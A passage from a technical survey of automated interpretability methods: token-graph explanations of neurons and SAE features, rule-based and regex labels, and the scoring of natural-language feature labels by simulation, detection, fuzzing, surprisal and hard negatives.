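To predict activations, a program goes through a new text token by token. If a token isn't at the top of the trie, the prediction is 0. If it is, the program steps backwards through the text and down the trie at the same time, for as long as the tokens match. When it reaches the end of a path, it returns the value stored there. When several paths matched, Foote and colleagues first used the value from the longest one and later used the highest value among them.

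| New text | Matching path | Predicted activation on "stop" | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He could not just stop | not, any token, stop | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| It will never, ever stop | None | 0 | 0.70 |
| Ready or not, stop here | not, any token, stop | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The first prediction is correct and the other two are wrong. In "never, ever stop", the comma puts "never" three places before "stop" instead of two, so a wildcard, which stands for exactly one token, can't fill the gap. In "Ready or not, stop here", the tokens match, but "not" doesn't modify "stop".

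Someone looking at the graph might not expect the second error. Foote and colleagues leave out the wildcards when they draw a graph, and they merge identical tokens at the same depth. The drawing would show "never" leading to "stop" without showing that the distance between them matters. It is easier to read than the trie, but it suggests a looser rule than the one used to make the predictions.

### How well the graphs predicted neurons

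Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages of 1,024 tokens with the highest activations in the training data. They built the graph from ten of these, chosen at random, and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above half of its maximum.

They compared the graphs with two simple tables built from the same ten passages. The token lookup stores the highest activation seen for each token and ignores the context. The 5-gram lookup makes a prediction only if the five preceding tokens also match. The table below gives averages over all the neurons in a layer. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

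| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token lookup F1 | 5-gram lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both tables in every layer. The token lookup had slightly higher recall than the graphs, but its precision was only 0.45 in layer 0 and 0.20 in layer 5, because it predicts a firing wherever a familiar token appears. In layer 0, the 5-gram lookup had a precision of 0.97 but found only 13 percent of the firings. Trimming and masking let N2G compromise between the two lookups by determining separately for each passage how much context to require.

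Even so, F1 falls by almost half from the first layer to the last. By layer 5, more than 60 percent of the graph's predicted firings are wrong for the average neuron. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract concepts, which can appear as many tokens in many contexts. Ten passages cover only a small part of that range.

The test was also fairly easy in some ways. It used only passages with the strongest activations, so it didn't measure how well the graphs predict weaker ones. It also left out ordinary text in which the neuron never fires strongly, where a graph could produce many more false alarms. The subject model used SoLU, an activation function designed to make each neuron respond to one thing. Foote and colleagues warn that the graphs could capture less of a neuron's behaviour in a typical model.

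Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on a single Tesla T4, a small graphics processor, or about nine seconds for each of the 18,432 neurons. At that speed, a million features would take more than 100 days on the same processor, and a larger subject model would take longer. N2G saves computation mainly in testing, because checking a graph only requires a search for matching tokens, while checking a prose label requires a language model to read every test passage.

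### Searching and comparing graphs

Graphs are also easy to search. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appears both as a pivot and as context. They found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens as long as they are part of a repeated sequence, such as "ab...ab". They also searched for import statements, the lines that load other code into a program, and found neurons for the syntax of Go and Python. Searching prose labels this way would depend on how the explainer phrased each one.

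They also compared every pair of neurons in the model, about 170 million pairs. In 60 pairs, the two neurons' graphs shared more than 90 percent of their pivot tokens and more than 90 percent of their context tokens. One pair, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4, had identical graphs. Finding such pairs could help someone remove a behaviour from a model, since switching off one neuron may do little if another responds to the same text.

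The graph of a unit with several unrelated meanings is often in several separate pieces. One neuron's graph had three, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". N2G keeps every pattern in the passages it receives, including rare ones that a short prose label might omit, but it can't include a meaning that is absent from those passages.

### The version for SAE features

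Gao and colleagues used N2G because they wanted to measure the precision of explanations, and having GPT-4 read enough text for that was too expensive. They applied it to SAEs for GPT-2 small and changed several of its steps.

For each feature, they took a random sample of up to 16 activations instead of the strongest ones. They trimmed each passage to the shortest ending that kept at least half of the activation. Then they replaced the token at each position with padding and made the position a wildcard if the feature stayed active. They don't describe using a helper model to suggest other words. The explanation is a collection of short token sequences with wildcards.

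They also added padding at the beginning of the text to see whether the feature depended on its position. This matters because trimming moves tokens to the start of the text, and in most of GPT-2's layers the internal activity at the first token is more than ten times as large as at other tokens. One of the most frequently active features in these SAEs activates most strongly on the first token, apparently whatever that token is. Explaining this feature with a list of words that happened to come first would be misleading.

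Recall comes from a second sample of 16 activations, which is enough to compare averages over many features but too few to judge one feature precisely. If an explanation catches 56 percent of all of a feature's activations, the recall measured on 16 of them could easily fall anywhere between 30 and 80 percent.

Gao and colleagues show an example of a good explanation and a bad one. The good one has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and its test passages contain words such as "pranks", "Prankster" and "Puns". A few token sequences can identify such words almost without error, but they miss forms that weren't in the first sample. The bad explanation has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, and its test passages are full of dates, times and serial numbers, such as "06h30" and "04Jul65". The tokenizer can split numbers like these in many ways, so the exact pieces from 16 passages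 are little help in recognizing the next number. The pieces also appear in unrelated text, and the explanation matched digits in web addresses.

The method also allowed a comparison of types of SAE. With the same number of features and similar sparsity, explanations for TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU SAEs and over 90 percent of their precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. That fits with how TopK removes weak activations, but it is less clear that the features themselves have simpler meanings.

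Features were generally easier to explain in SAEs with more features in total and fewer active at once. The exception was an SAE with 2,048 features and 512 active at every token. Its average feature is active on a quarter of all tokens, so a very broad pattern can score well without explaining anything of interest. As with neurons, features from earlier layers were easier to describe with token patterns. Later layers did better on other measures of quality, such as whether the SAE had a feature for a known concept. Choosing a layer for its high N2G scores would therefore favour simple features over useful ones.

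### Rebuilding the model's activity from explanations

Average precision and recall give every feature the same weight, although some matter far more to the model than others. Gao and colleagues proposed a test called explanation reconstruction that accounts for this. They used the explanations to predict all the features' activations and fed the predictions into the SAE's decoder. They then replaced the subject model's real activity with the result and measured how well the model still predicted the next token.

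The values stored in a trie may be on the wrong scale for this, so each feature's predictions need a correction. If $s$ is the predicted activation and $a$ the real one, the multiplier $c$ that makes the average of $(a - cs)^2$ as small as possible is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of training tokens. Suppose a graph predicts a value of 1 at four tokens, and the real activations there are 8, 7, 0 and 0. Then $c$ is 15/4, or 3.75. Without the two false alarms it would be 7.5. An explanation with low precision therefore adds activity where there should be none, and it also adds too little where it is right.

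In the decoder's weighted sum, the corrected prediction $cs$ then takes the place of each feature's real activation.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, explanations from N2G gave a lower loss than a baseline that explained only pairs of neighbouring tokens. Larger and sparser SAEs gave better results. Beating this baseline is a modest success, since a language model has to do much more than recognize pairs of tokens. But the test addresses the important question of how much of the model's performance would be left if it could use only what people can explain.

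A single loss figure doesn't show which explanations are inaccurate. It also includes the SAE's own error, which would remain even with perfect explanations. To separate that error from the error the explanations add, a researcher can compare this loss with the loss when the SAE's real activations go through the decoder.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, applied a similar method to attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict, from the text alone, which tokens a head attends to. Then they replaced heads with programs, starting with the heads whose programs matched them best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 percent on average across three models.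 Generating all the programs for four models cost about $150.

Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting the same heads. In one of the models, TinyLlama, this did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. If a component, such as a head or an SAE feature, barely affects the model's output, almost any explanation of it will pass a replacement test, so the test should always include a version with the component deleted.

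### Why exact tokens can't express a concept

In the longer paper's version of N2G, the helper model replaces only the context, never the pivot. A graph can therefore predict an activation only on tokens that were pivots in the original passages, which means at most ten tokens for ten passages. If a neuron responds to days of the week and none of the ten passages has "Thursday" as its pivot, the graph will predict zero for every "Thursday". It may also treat "Monday" and "monday" as unrelated, since they are different tokens.

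Some SAE features respond to far more tokens than this. Gao and colleagues calculated an effective number of tokens for each feature, which equals $k$ if the feature is equally active on $k$ different tokens. This number was below 100 for about a quarter of the features but reached 1,000 for some of the rest. A sample of 16 activations can include only a small fraction of a thousand tokens.

More passages would help with a long list of words, but they can't cover every way of expressing a concept. For example, "They refused to stop" and "Nothing could make her stop" both express something like negation. In GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found features that respond to the same concept in several languages and others for technical ideas such as rings in algebra. They acknowledge that N2G can capture only very simple patterns. Foote and colleagues suggested matching tokens by their embeddings, lists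 of numbers that are similar for tokens with similar meanings. That would let "Thursday" match "Wednesday", but someone would have to choose a similarity threshold, and the match would no longer be exact.

Token patterns may suit many features in small models. In one SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a single token is enough to activate 76 percent of features. Those features may also respond to other things, so this figure sets no limit on how much a graph would miss. It does suggest that N2G is worth trying first, because checking it takes little compute. A graph with high precision and recall on ordinary text is a better explanation than a sentence, because it is clear exactly what the graph covers. If its recall is low, the feature may depend on a concept, on more distant text or on words that weren't in the sample.

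### Rules and structured languages since 2025

Few researchers have built directly on N2G. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) also make a graph for each SAE feature, but they only connect tokens that often appear together near strong activations, without masking anything or predicting activations. They wanted to group 2,048 GPT-2 features by the kind of text each responds to, such as punctuation or ordinary words. A simple count of each feature's tokens put 85 percent of features in a group of their own kind, compared with 76 percent for the graphs.

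Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) come closer to the original idea in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and described the features with rules such as "If ... then". This rule predicts that the feature is active on "then" if "If" appears anywhere before it, which avoids the error with "never, ever stop".

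Friedman and colleagues derive the rules from the model's weights instead of masking tokens. For each pair of an earlier token and a current token, they calculate how strongly the attention head attends from the current token to the earlier one, and how much the earlier token then raises the feature's activation. If both numbers are positive, the pair becomes a candidate rule. In later layers, the items in a pair are themselves features, which need their own explanations. They found that about 100 rules per feature describe a majority of features well, though the results were worse in later layers. They tested the rules on each feature's strongest activations and on random text where the feature was inactive, so broad rules had an advantage. A description with 100 rules is also hard for a person to understand.

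Friedman and colleagues' most useful result for judging N2G concerns words that suppress a feature. One feature is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but much less so if "twitter" appears in the text. Rules of this kind apply to more than a quarter of the features, even in the first layer. N2G is unlikely to find suppressing words because it starts from passages where the feature is active. If one appears in such a passage, hiding it makes the activation rise. For example, a rise from 8 to 10 gives an importance of 1 − 10/8, or −0.25. That is below the threshold, so the program turns the word into a wildcard. N2G could detect some of these words by keeping large negative values. Friedman and colleagues also found features that depend on how often a word occurs, such as one that is more active when "games" appears several times, and a path through a trie can't represent such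 a count.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the structure of a rule but let it refer to meanings. They designed a small language for labels, based on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that responds to a time followed by "p.m.". Labels can also limit a pattern to a certain context.

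With GPT-4o mini as the explainer, these labels were about as accurate as prose. They were also much more consistent. Boggust and colleagues gave the explainer different random samples of the same feature's activating passages and counted how often it produced exactly the same label:

| Type of label | Identical labels | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 33.6% | 41 |
| Prose, from a list of tokens with activations | 12.2% | 55 |
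| Prose, from passages with active tokens marked | 0.0% | 139 |

Identical labels make it easier to find features that do the same thing. For example, two features had different prose labels, "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but the same semantic regex, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. People also seem able to use the labels. In a study with 24 AI experts, participants wrote phrases meant to activate a feature and one meant to narrowly miss activating it. They did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of 12 features.

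However, the ability to express concepts makes semantic regexes harder to test than N2G's graphs. Only a language model or a person can decide whether a word belongs to a "field", so predictions are no longer quick or exact. The categories can also be ambiguous. For example, the label `[:field musician:]` for a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it.

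Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, instead used regular expressions, which can be run without a language model once they are written. They sorted the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B into 128 groups and had Claude Opus 5 write a pattern for each group. Each pattern was meant to have a higher value in documents where the group's features are active more often. Claude first saw the features' Neuronpedia labels and some typical tokens, then received a score for each attempt and tried again.

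On new documents, the average rank correlation between the patterns and the features was 0.47. Ignoring ties, the patterns and features ranked about 73 percent of document pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.39 without the feedback on scores and 0.29 without any information about the features.

These patterns describe groups of features over whole documents, which is a much looser task than predicting one feature at one token. The instructions also ruled out ordinary content words, so the patterns can refer only to things like punctuation, digits, capital letters and layout. They were still good enough to decide which of several language models should answer a question. The system matched the best neural text encoder in the comparison, with 76.43 percent accuracy against 76.41 percent, and took about two milliseconds per question on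 an ordinary processor.

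## Scoring an explanation against the feature's activations

A token graph predicts activations by itself, but a label in ordinary language has to be interpreted. In most tests, another language model, called the scorer, makes predictions from the label alone, and a program compares them with the feature's real activations. The tests differ in what the scorer has to predict and which passages it sees, so the same label can score 0.9 on one test and do worse than guessing on another.

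### Simulation

Simulation is the method from OpenAI's 2023 neuron project. The scorer predicts a number for every token in a passage, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions and activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter. For example, in "You can't stop the rain", the invented feature has an activation of 7.4 on "stop" and 0.9 on "the". A scorer that predicts 10 on "stop" and 0 everywhere else gets 0.99.

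Since a feature is off at nearly every token, the correlation mostly measures whether the scorer found the few active ones. If predictions and activations were either on or off, the correlation would be close to $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$, both computed over tokens. A label that led the scorer to mark every active token and an equal number of inactive ones would still score about 0.7.

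Simulation scores are much lower in practice, because the scorer has to find the exact token. Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.29 for labels by Llama 3.1 70B and −0.02 for random labels. Labels written by a person scored 0.36, although they did no better than the model's labels on detection or fuzzing. Simulation may therefore measure some precision about tokens that the other two tests miss.

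The main weakness of simulation scoring is the choice of passages. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers use few passages per feature, usually the ones with the strongest activations, sometimes with random text mixed in. OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that a label accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Such a label can still be wrong about weak activations and about similar text where the neuron is off. The labels that Huang and colleagues found to have low precision, as described earlier, were among those with the highest simulation scores.

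### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five passages in random order, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage (1) or not (0). The scorer doesn't have to identify where the feature is active, which makes detection a good test of whether a label describes the right kind of text, but a label can be wrong about the active token without getting a lower score.

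The numbers of active and inactive passages may differ, so the usual score is balanced accuracy, which *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* writes out:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages judged active}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages judged inactive}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

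In 2024 EleutherAI tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 20 that didn't. A scorer that marked every passage as activating would be right 71 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the tokens a feature activates on. The scorer sees passages with some tokens between angle brackets and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For the invented feature, "you can't «stop» the rain" is a correct example and "you can't stop the «rain»" is an incorrect one. EleutherAI made its incorrect examples by marking random inactive tokens in active passages, with as many tokens marked as the feature normally activates on. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a different mix, with half the examples marked correctly,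 a quarter marked wrongly in active passages, and a quarter marked at random in inactive passages.

This mix affects what a fuzzing score means. If the wrong marks are in unrelated passages, the scorer can reject them by topic without considering which tokens are marked. If they are in active passages, the test is harder, and EleutherAI found that its scorer, Llama 3 70B, almost never recognized the wrong marks. Even then, a randomly chosen token is usually an easy alternative to the right one. In "You can't stop the rain", a random mark might fall on "You" or "rain", but the passage has no second "stop" to test whether the label should mention the negation. A label can therefore score well on fuzzing if it names the right words but omits the context in which the feature activates on them.

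### Surprisal and embedding similarity

Surprisal needs no answers from the scorer. The idea is that a good label should make an active passage less surprising to a language model. The scorer is a base model, one that only continues text, and the program calculates how probable it finds the passage $x$ after reading the label $z$, compared with an uninformative label $\tilde{z}$:

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

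Paulo and colleagues use "Various unrelated sentences" as the uninformative label. The label "the word 'stop' after a negation" should raise the probability of "You can't stop the rain" more than the probability of a sentence about a committee meeting. The final score is the AUROC, the chance that a random active passage has a higher $V$ than a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

$V$ adds up the effect on every token, so a label that fits the topic of a whole passage can change $V$ much more than a label about one token in 32. Surprisal should therefore suit features for topics better than features for single words.

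Embedding similarity uses a small model to convert the label and each passage into vectors, then measures how closely the direction of each passage's vector matches that of the label's. The score is again an AUROC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and got similar scores from one with 7 billion. The test favours labels that share their subject with the active passages. It is unsuited to grammatical features, because a passage that contains a conjunction is rarely about conjunctions.

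### The generation score

All the tests so far start with passages from a corpus. The generation score starts with the label. A language model writes several texts that fit it, ten in EleutherAI's version, and the subject model reads them. If $m$ is the number of texts and $a(x_j)$ is the feature's highest activation on text $j$, then

$$\text{generation score} = \frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{\,j : a(x_j) > 0\,\}\bigr|$$

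This estimates the label's precision on invented text instead of ordinary text, which is useful because the right counterexamples may not appear in a corpus. Given the label "the word 'stop'", the writer will probably produce sentences about buses and traffic lights, and the feature will stay off. EleutherAI found that many labels failed to produce activating text, which is consistent with the later results of He and colleagues.

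The score does not measure recall. The explanation "the phrase 'can't stop'" would get a perfect score, although it misses every "don't stop". An explanation that is too broad can also get a high score by chance. EleutherAI points out that a writer given "stop" might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop". Using more texts and telling the writer to vary them reduces this risk.

A low score may mean that the label is too broad, that the writer misunderstood it, or that the feature does not activate reliably on new text that resembles its examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures this reliability without using labels.

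### Costs and agreement

Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score labels on 100 passages per feature:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
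| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding similarity costs about $50. The cheaper kind of simulation takes its predictions for a whole passage from the scorer's internal probabilities, which providers of the leading closed models don't reveal. Anyone without a local model therefore has to use the more expensive kind, which costs about 30 times as much as detection. These are 2025 prices for older models, but the ratios depend mainly on the number of tokens and should stay accurate for longer.

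To see how well the scores agree, Paulo and colleagues calculated all five for 800 labels from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. They also asked people to rate 81 labels, each on at least five passages. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the labels in the same order.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
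| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree because both test the label against individual tokens. Embedding similarity and surprisal test it against the passage as a whole, so they also agree with each other. Detection has something in common with each pair. A researcher who can run only two scores learns more from fuzzing and detection than from fuzzing and simulation, which overlap slightly more and take more compute.

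The human ratings support fuzzing less strongly than they seem to. With 81 labels, the uncertainty around fuzzing's value of 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the values for simulation and detection. The four-step rating scale, which runs from "not related to the text" to a label that describes the activation of the tokens, also has no step for a label that fits the passage but would fit thousands of inactive passages too. Agreement with these ratings is therefore little evidence that a score can catch labels that are too broad.

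Scores also depend on which model does the scoring. For the same labels, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 with the 70B model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the 70B model on fuzzing but gave higher simulation scores, 0.33 against 0.29. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers may therefore come from the scorer rather than the labels.

### Finding a fault from two scores

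When two scores disagree about a label, the disagreement often shows what is wrong with it. Paulo and colleagues give four cases from Gemma 2 9B:

| What the label describes | High score | Low score | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to more information | Fuzzing 0.90 | Detection 0.43 | Right words, but no context |
| Web addresses with query parameters | Fuzzing 0.97 | Simulation 0.19 | Doesn't say which part of the address |
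| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation 0.73 | Embedding 0.43 | Fits the tokens but resembles none of the passages |
| Words that connect clauses or show movement | Embedding 0.74 | Simulation 0.04 | Right subject, wrong tokens |

The linking-verb feature is active on "is" in passages such as "This is needed because" and "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, the "is" was marked, and the scorer correctly accepted it as a linking verb. In detection, no words were marked, and linking verbs are very common. The scorer classified the two active passages as inactive and wrongly predicted that the feature would be active in a sentence ending "is better in the long run". The label identifies the right kind of word but not which of its many uses activate the feature. In both active passages the verb follows "this", so a label that mentions "this" would be a natural one to try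 next.

The high fuzzing score for the web addresses is misleading. According to Paulo and colleagues, the scorer was shown either marked links or marked text that wasn't a link, so it only had to recognize a web address. In simulation, it had to identify which parts of the address were active, and it couldn't. Fuzzing with wrong marks on other parts of the same address would have revealed this failure, and would still have taken less compute than simulation.

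The feature with the label about logical operators responds to "plus", as in "plus installation and construction costs". The scorer inferred this from the label and simulated the activations well. The embedding model compared an abstract description of grammar with sentences about building costs, potato bread and comic books, and gave a low similarity score. A low embedding score is therefore not a reason to discard a label about grammar or single words.

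The movement label has the opposite problem. Many of the active passages do mention movement, so the embedding score is high. But in one passage the feature was active in "to close down", while the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and on a later "to". The label might be good enough for finding relevant passages, but it would mislead someone trying to understand what the feature responds to.

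### Why broad labels score well

Almost all the standard tests score overly broad labels too highly, and comparing scores that share this fault can't reveal it. Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, first noticed this with the "don't stop" neuron described earlier. The label "the word 'stop'" is wrong for most uses of the word, but a test includes few of those uses, because its active passages contain "stop" after a negation and its inactive passages are random text, which rarely contains the word.

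The invented feature shows how large the effect is. Suppose a detection test has 100 active passages and 100 inactive ones. Half of the active passages contain "can't stop" and the other half "don't stop", one in 200 random inactive passages contains "stop", and the scorer applies every label perfectly. The table shows the expected balanced accuracy.

| Label | Random inactive passages | Half random, half other uses of "stop" | Only other uses of "stop" |
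|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The phrase "can't stop" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Stop" after a negation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random passages, the broad label scores as well as the correct one. Only the narrow label scores lower, because it misses half the active passages. Researchers therefore call such scores biased towards recall. An explainer that learns from these scores, or a person who uses them to pick the best of several labels, will come to favor broad ones.

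Simulation has the same bias. For example, a feature may be active on only some uses of "stop" while a broad label covers all of them. If the test uses five active passages and five random ones without "stop", each 32 tokens long, and the feature is equally strong on every "stop" in the active passages, the broad label gets a correlation of 1. Adding five passages with other uses of "stop", where the feature is inactive, lowers the correlation to 0.70, which would still have been a good score for a neuron in OpenAI's project.

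Real labels can be much vaguer than "the word 'stop'". *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* includes a label that begins "Structural elements in discourse" and also mentions speech attribution, prepositional phrases and formal markers. The label scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Almost every paragraph of English contains prepositional phrases, so the label would hardly help anyone find the feature's activations in ordinary text.

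### Hard negatives

The remedy is to include hard negatives, passages that resemble the active ones but leave the feature off. One of the two common ways to find them is to look for other SAE features whose decoder directions are similar to the target's and take passages where those features are on. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but left the results in an appendix, because its method didn't properly account for passages where both features are on. Every candidate passage has to be checked against the target's own activations.

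*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes this check. For each subject model, Qwen 2.5 32B labelled 100 randomly chosen features, and Mistral Small judged from the labels whether a feature was on in each passage. These are the average AUROCs for six of the eight models:

| Subject model | Random inactive passages | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
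| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |

For Gemma 2 9B, hard negatives remove almost half of the advantage over guessing. With random passages, the labels for Gemma 2 9B look clearly better than those for GPT-2, but with hard negatives the two sets score equally well. One possible reason is that the larger model's features are about more distinctive subjects, which are easy to tell from random text even with a poor label. The pattern was similar when the two language models swapped roles.

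The other way to find hard negatives is to search for inactive sentences that are similar to the active ones, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They report that these sentences are better at proving labels wrong and expose biases in existing explanation methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. They also use counterexamples to improve labels.

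Testing a label on similar sentences can show whether it covers too much text, while testing it on passages from neighbouring features can show whether it tells one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows why the second test matters, using a public set of 722 hand-labelled features. The set contains only 235 different labels, and 101 features are labelled "plural nouns". If two of these features activate on the same test passages, the label must get the same detection score for both. However high that score is, it can't reveal that the label fails to identify either feature.

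The set somewhat overstates the problem. The most common labels are mostly about grammatical number or gender, so many of the features come from the same small area of grammar. The features also come from two models and many layers, and features in early and late layers can reasonably share a label. But some of the notes that came with the labels describe real differences between features with the same label, such as "plural nouns" features that respond mainly in algebra or in scientific text.

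McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure this. For a feature $f$, let $D$ be a set of $k$ other features that tend to be on in the same passages. For each neighbour $g$ in $D$, a program takes a passage $t^+$ where $f$ is on and $g$ is off, and a passage $t^-$ where $g$ is on and $f$ is off. If $J(t)$ is the probability that the scorer gives for $f$ being on in passage $t$, judging from its label, then

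$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D} \Pr\bigl[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\bigr]$$

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs of passages each, and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as detection. That estimate seems too high, because 32 pairs are only 64 passages, fewer than the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used to compare explainers. McCann has not yet tested the score on automatic labels.

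Another proposal by McCann, which needs less compute, is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would be easy to cheat, since adding a meaningless word to a label would make it unique.

Hard negatives are rare in ordinary text, so a score based on them alone makes a label look worse than it would be in most uses. It is best to report scores on random passages and on hard negatives separately. A high score on random passages alone is weak evidence even about the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

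### From a test score to ordinary text

As an earlier example showed, a label that does well on a balanced test can have very low precision in ordinary text, where nearly every passage is inactive. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of their data. If $\pi$ is the share of passages where the feature is on, $R$ is the label's recall and $F$ is its false-positive rate, the share of inactive passages that it wrongly covers, then the precision in ordinary text is

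$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1 - \pi)}$$

A label with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 has a detection score of 0.9, well above the median in any of the experiments so far. If the feature is on in 0.1 percent of passages, then 1,000 passages in a million are active, and the label correctly predicts activation in 900 of them. It also wrongly predicts activation in a tenth of the 999,000 inactive passages, which is 99,900. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is therefore 900 / 100,800, or about 0.9 percent.

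The label "the word 'stop'" does better because it wrongly covers only one in 200 inactive passages. If the invented feature is active in 0.1 percent of passages, the label's precision is about 17 percent, although its detection score with random passages was 1.00.

To reach a precision of 50 percent with a recall of 0.9, a label for such a feature needs a false-positive rate of about 0.09 percent. A normal test is far too small to confirm that. If the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 inactive passages, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3 percent, which would mean a precision of only 3 percent. The scorer would have to judge about 3,000 inactive passages without a mistake to show that the precision is probably at least about 50 percent. Detection with Llama 70B on that many passages costs about 18 cents per feature, which is affordable for a few hundred important features but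 not for millions. An embedding model could reduce the cost by picking out the passages most likely to fit the label, since it has to process each passage only once for all features.

Some of the false positives are the scorer's mistakes. A person applying the same label might make fewer, so these figures depend on both the label and the scorer.

Whether low precision matters depends on how someone uses the label. Suppose a company monitors messages with a feature labeled "threats of violence". If the label has low precision, the feature is off in many messages that contain threats, so the monitor misses them. If the label has low recall, the feature is often on in messages without threats, so the monitor raises false alarms. High recall is enough for someone who only wants to know what a message is about when the feature is on, but someone who treats an inactive feature as a sign that there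 are no threats needs high precision.

### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

A low score can mean that the label is poor or that the feature has no simple description. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to tell these cases apart with several measures. Clarity uses text that a language model writes to fit the label. Responsiveness and purity use natural text, some of it from the feature's strongest activations and some from weaker ones. A language model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2, depending on how clearly it fits the label, and the program discards the passages rated 1. Discarding them is reasonable, because GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o's rating on only 45 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated 1, compared with 93 percent of those it rated 0 and 79 percent of those it rated 2.

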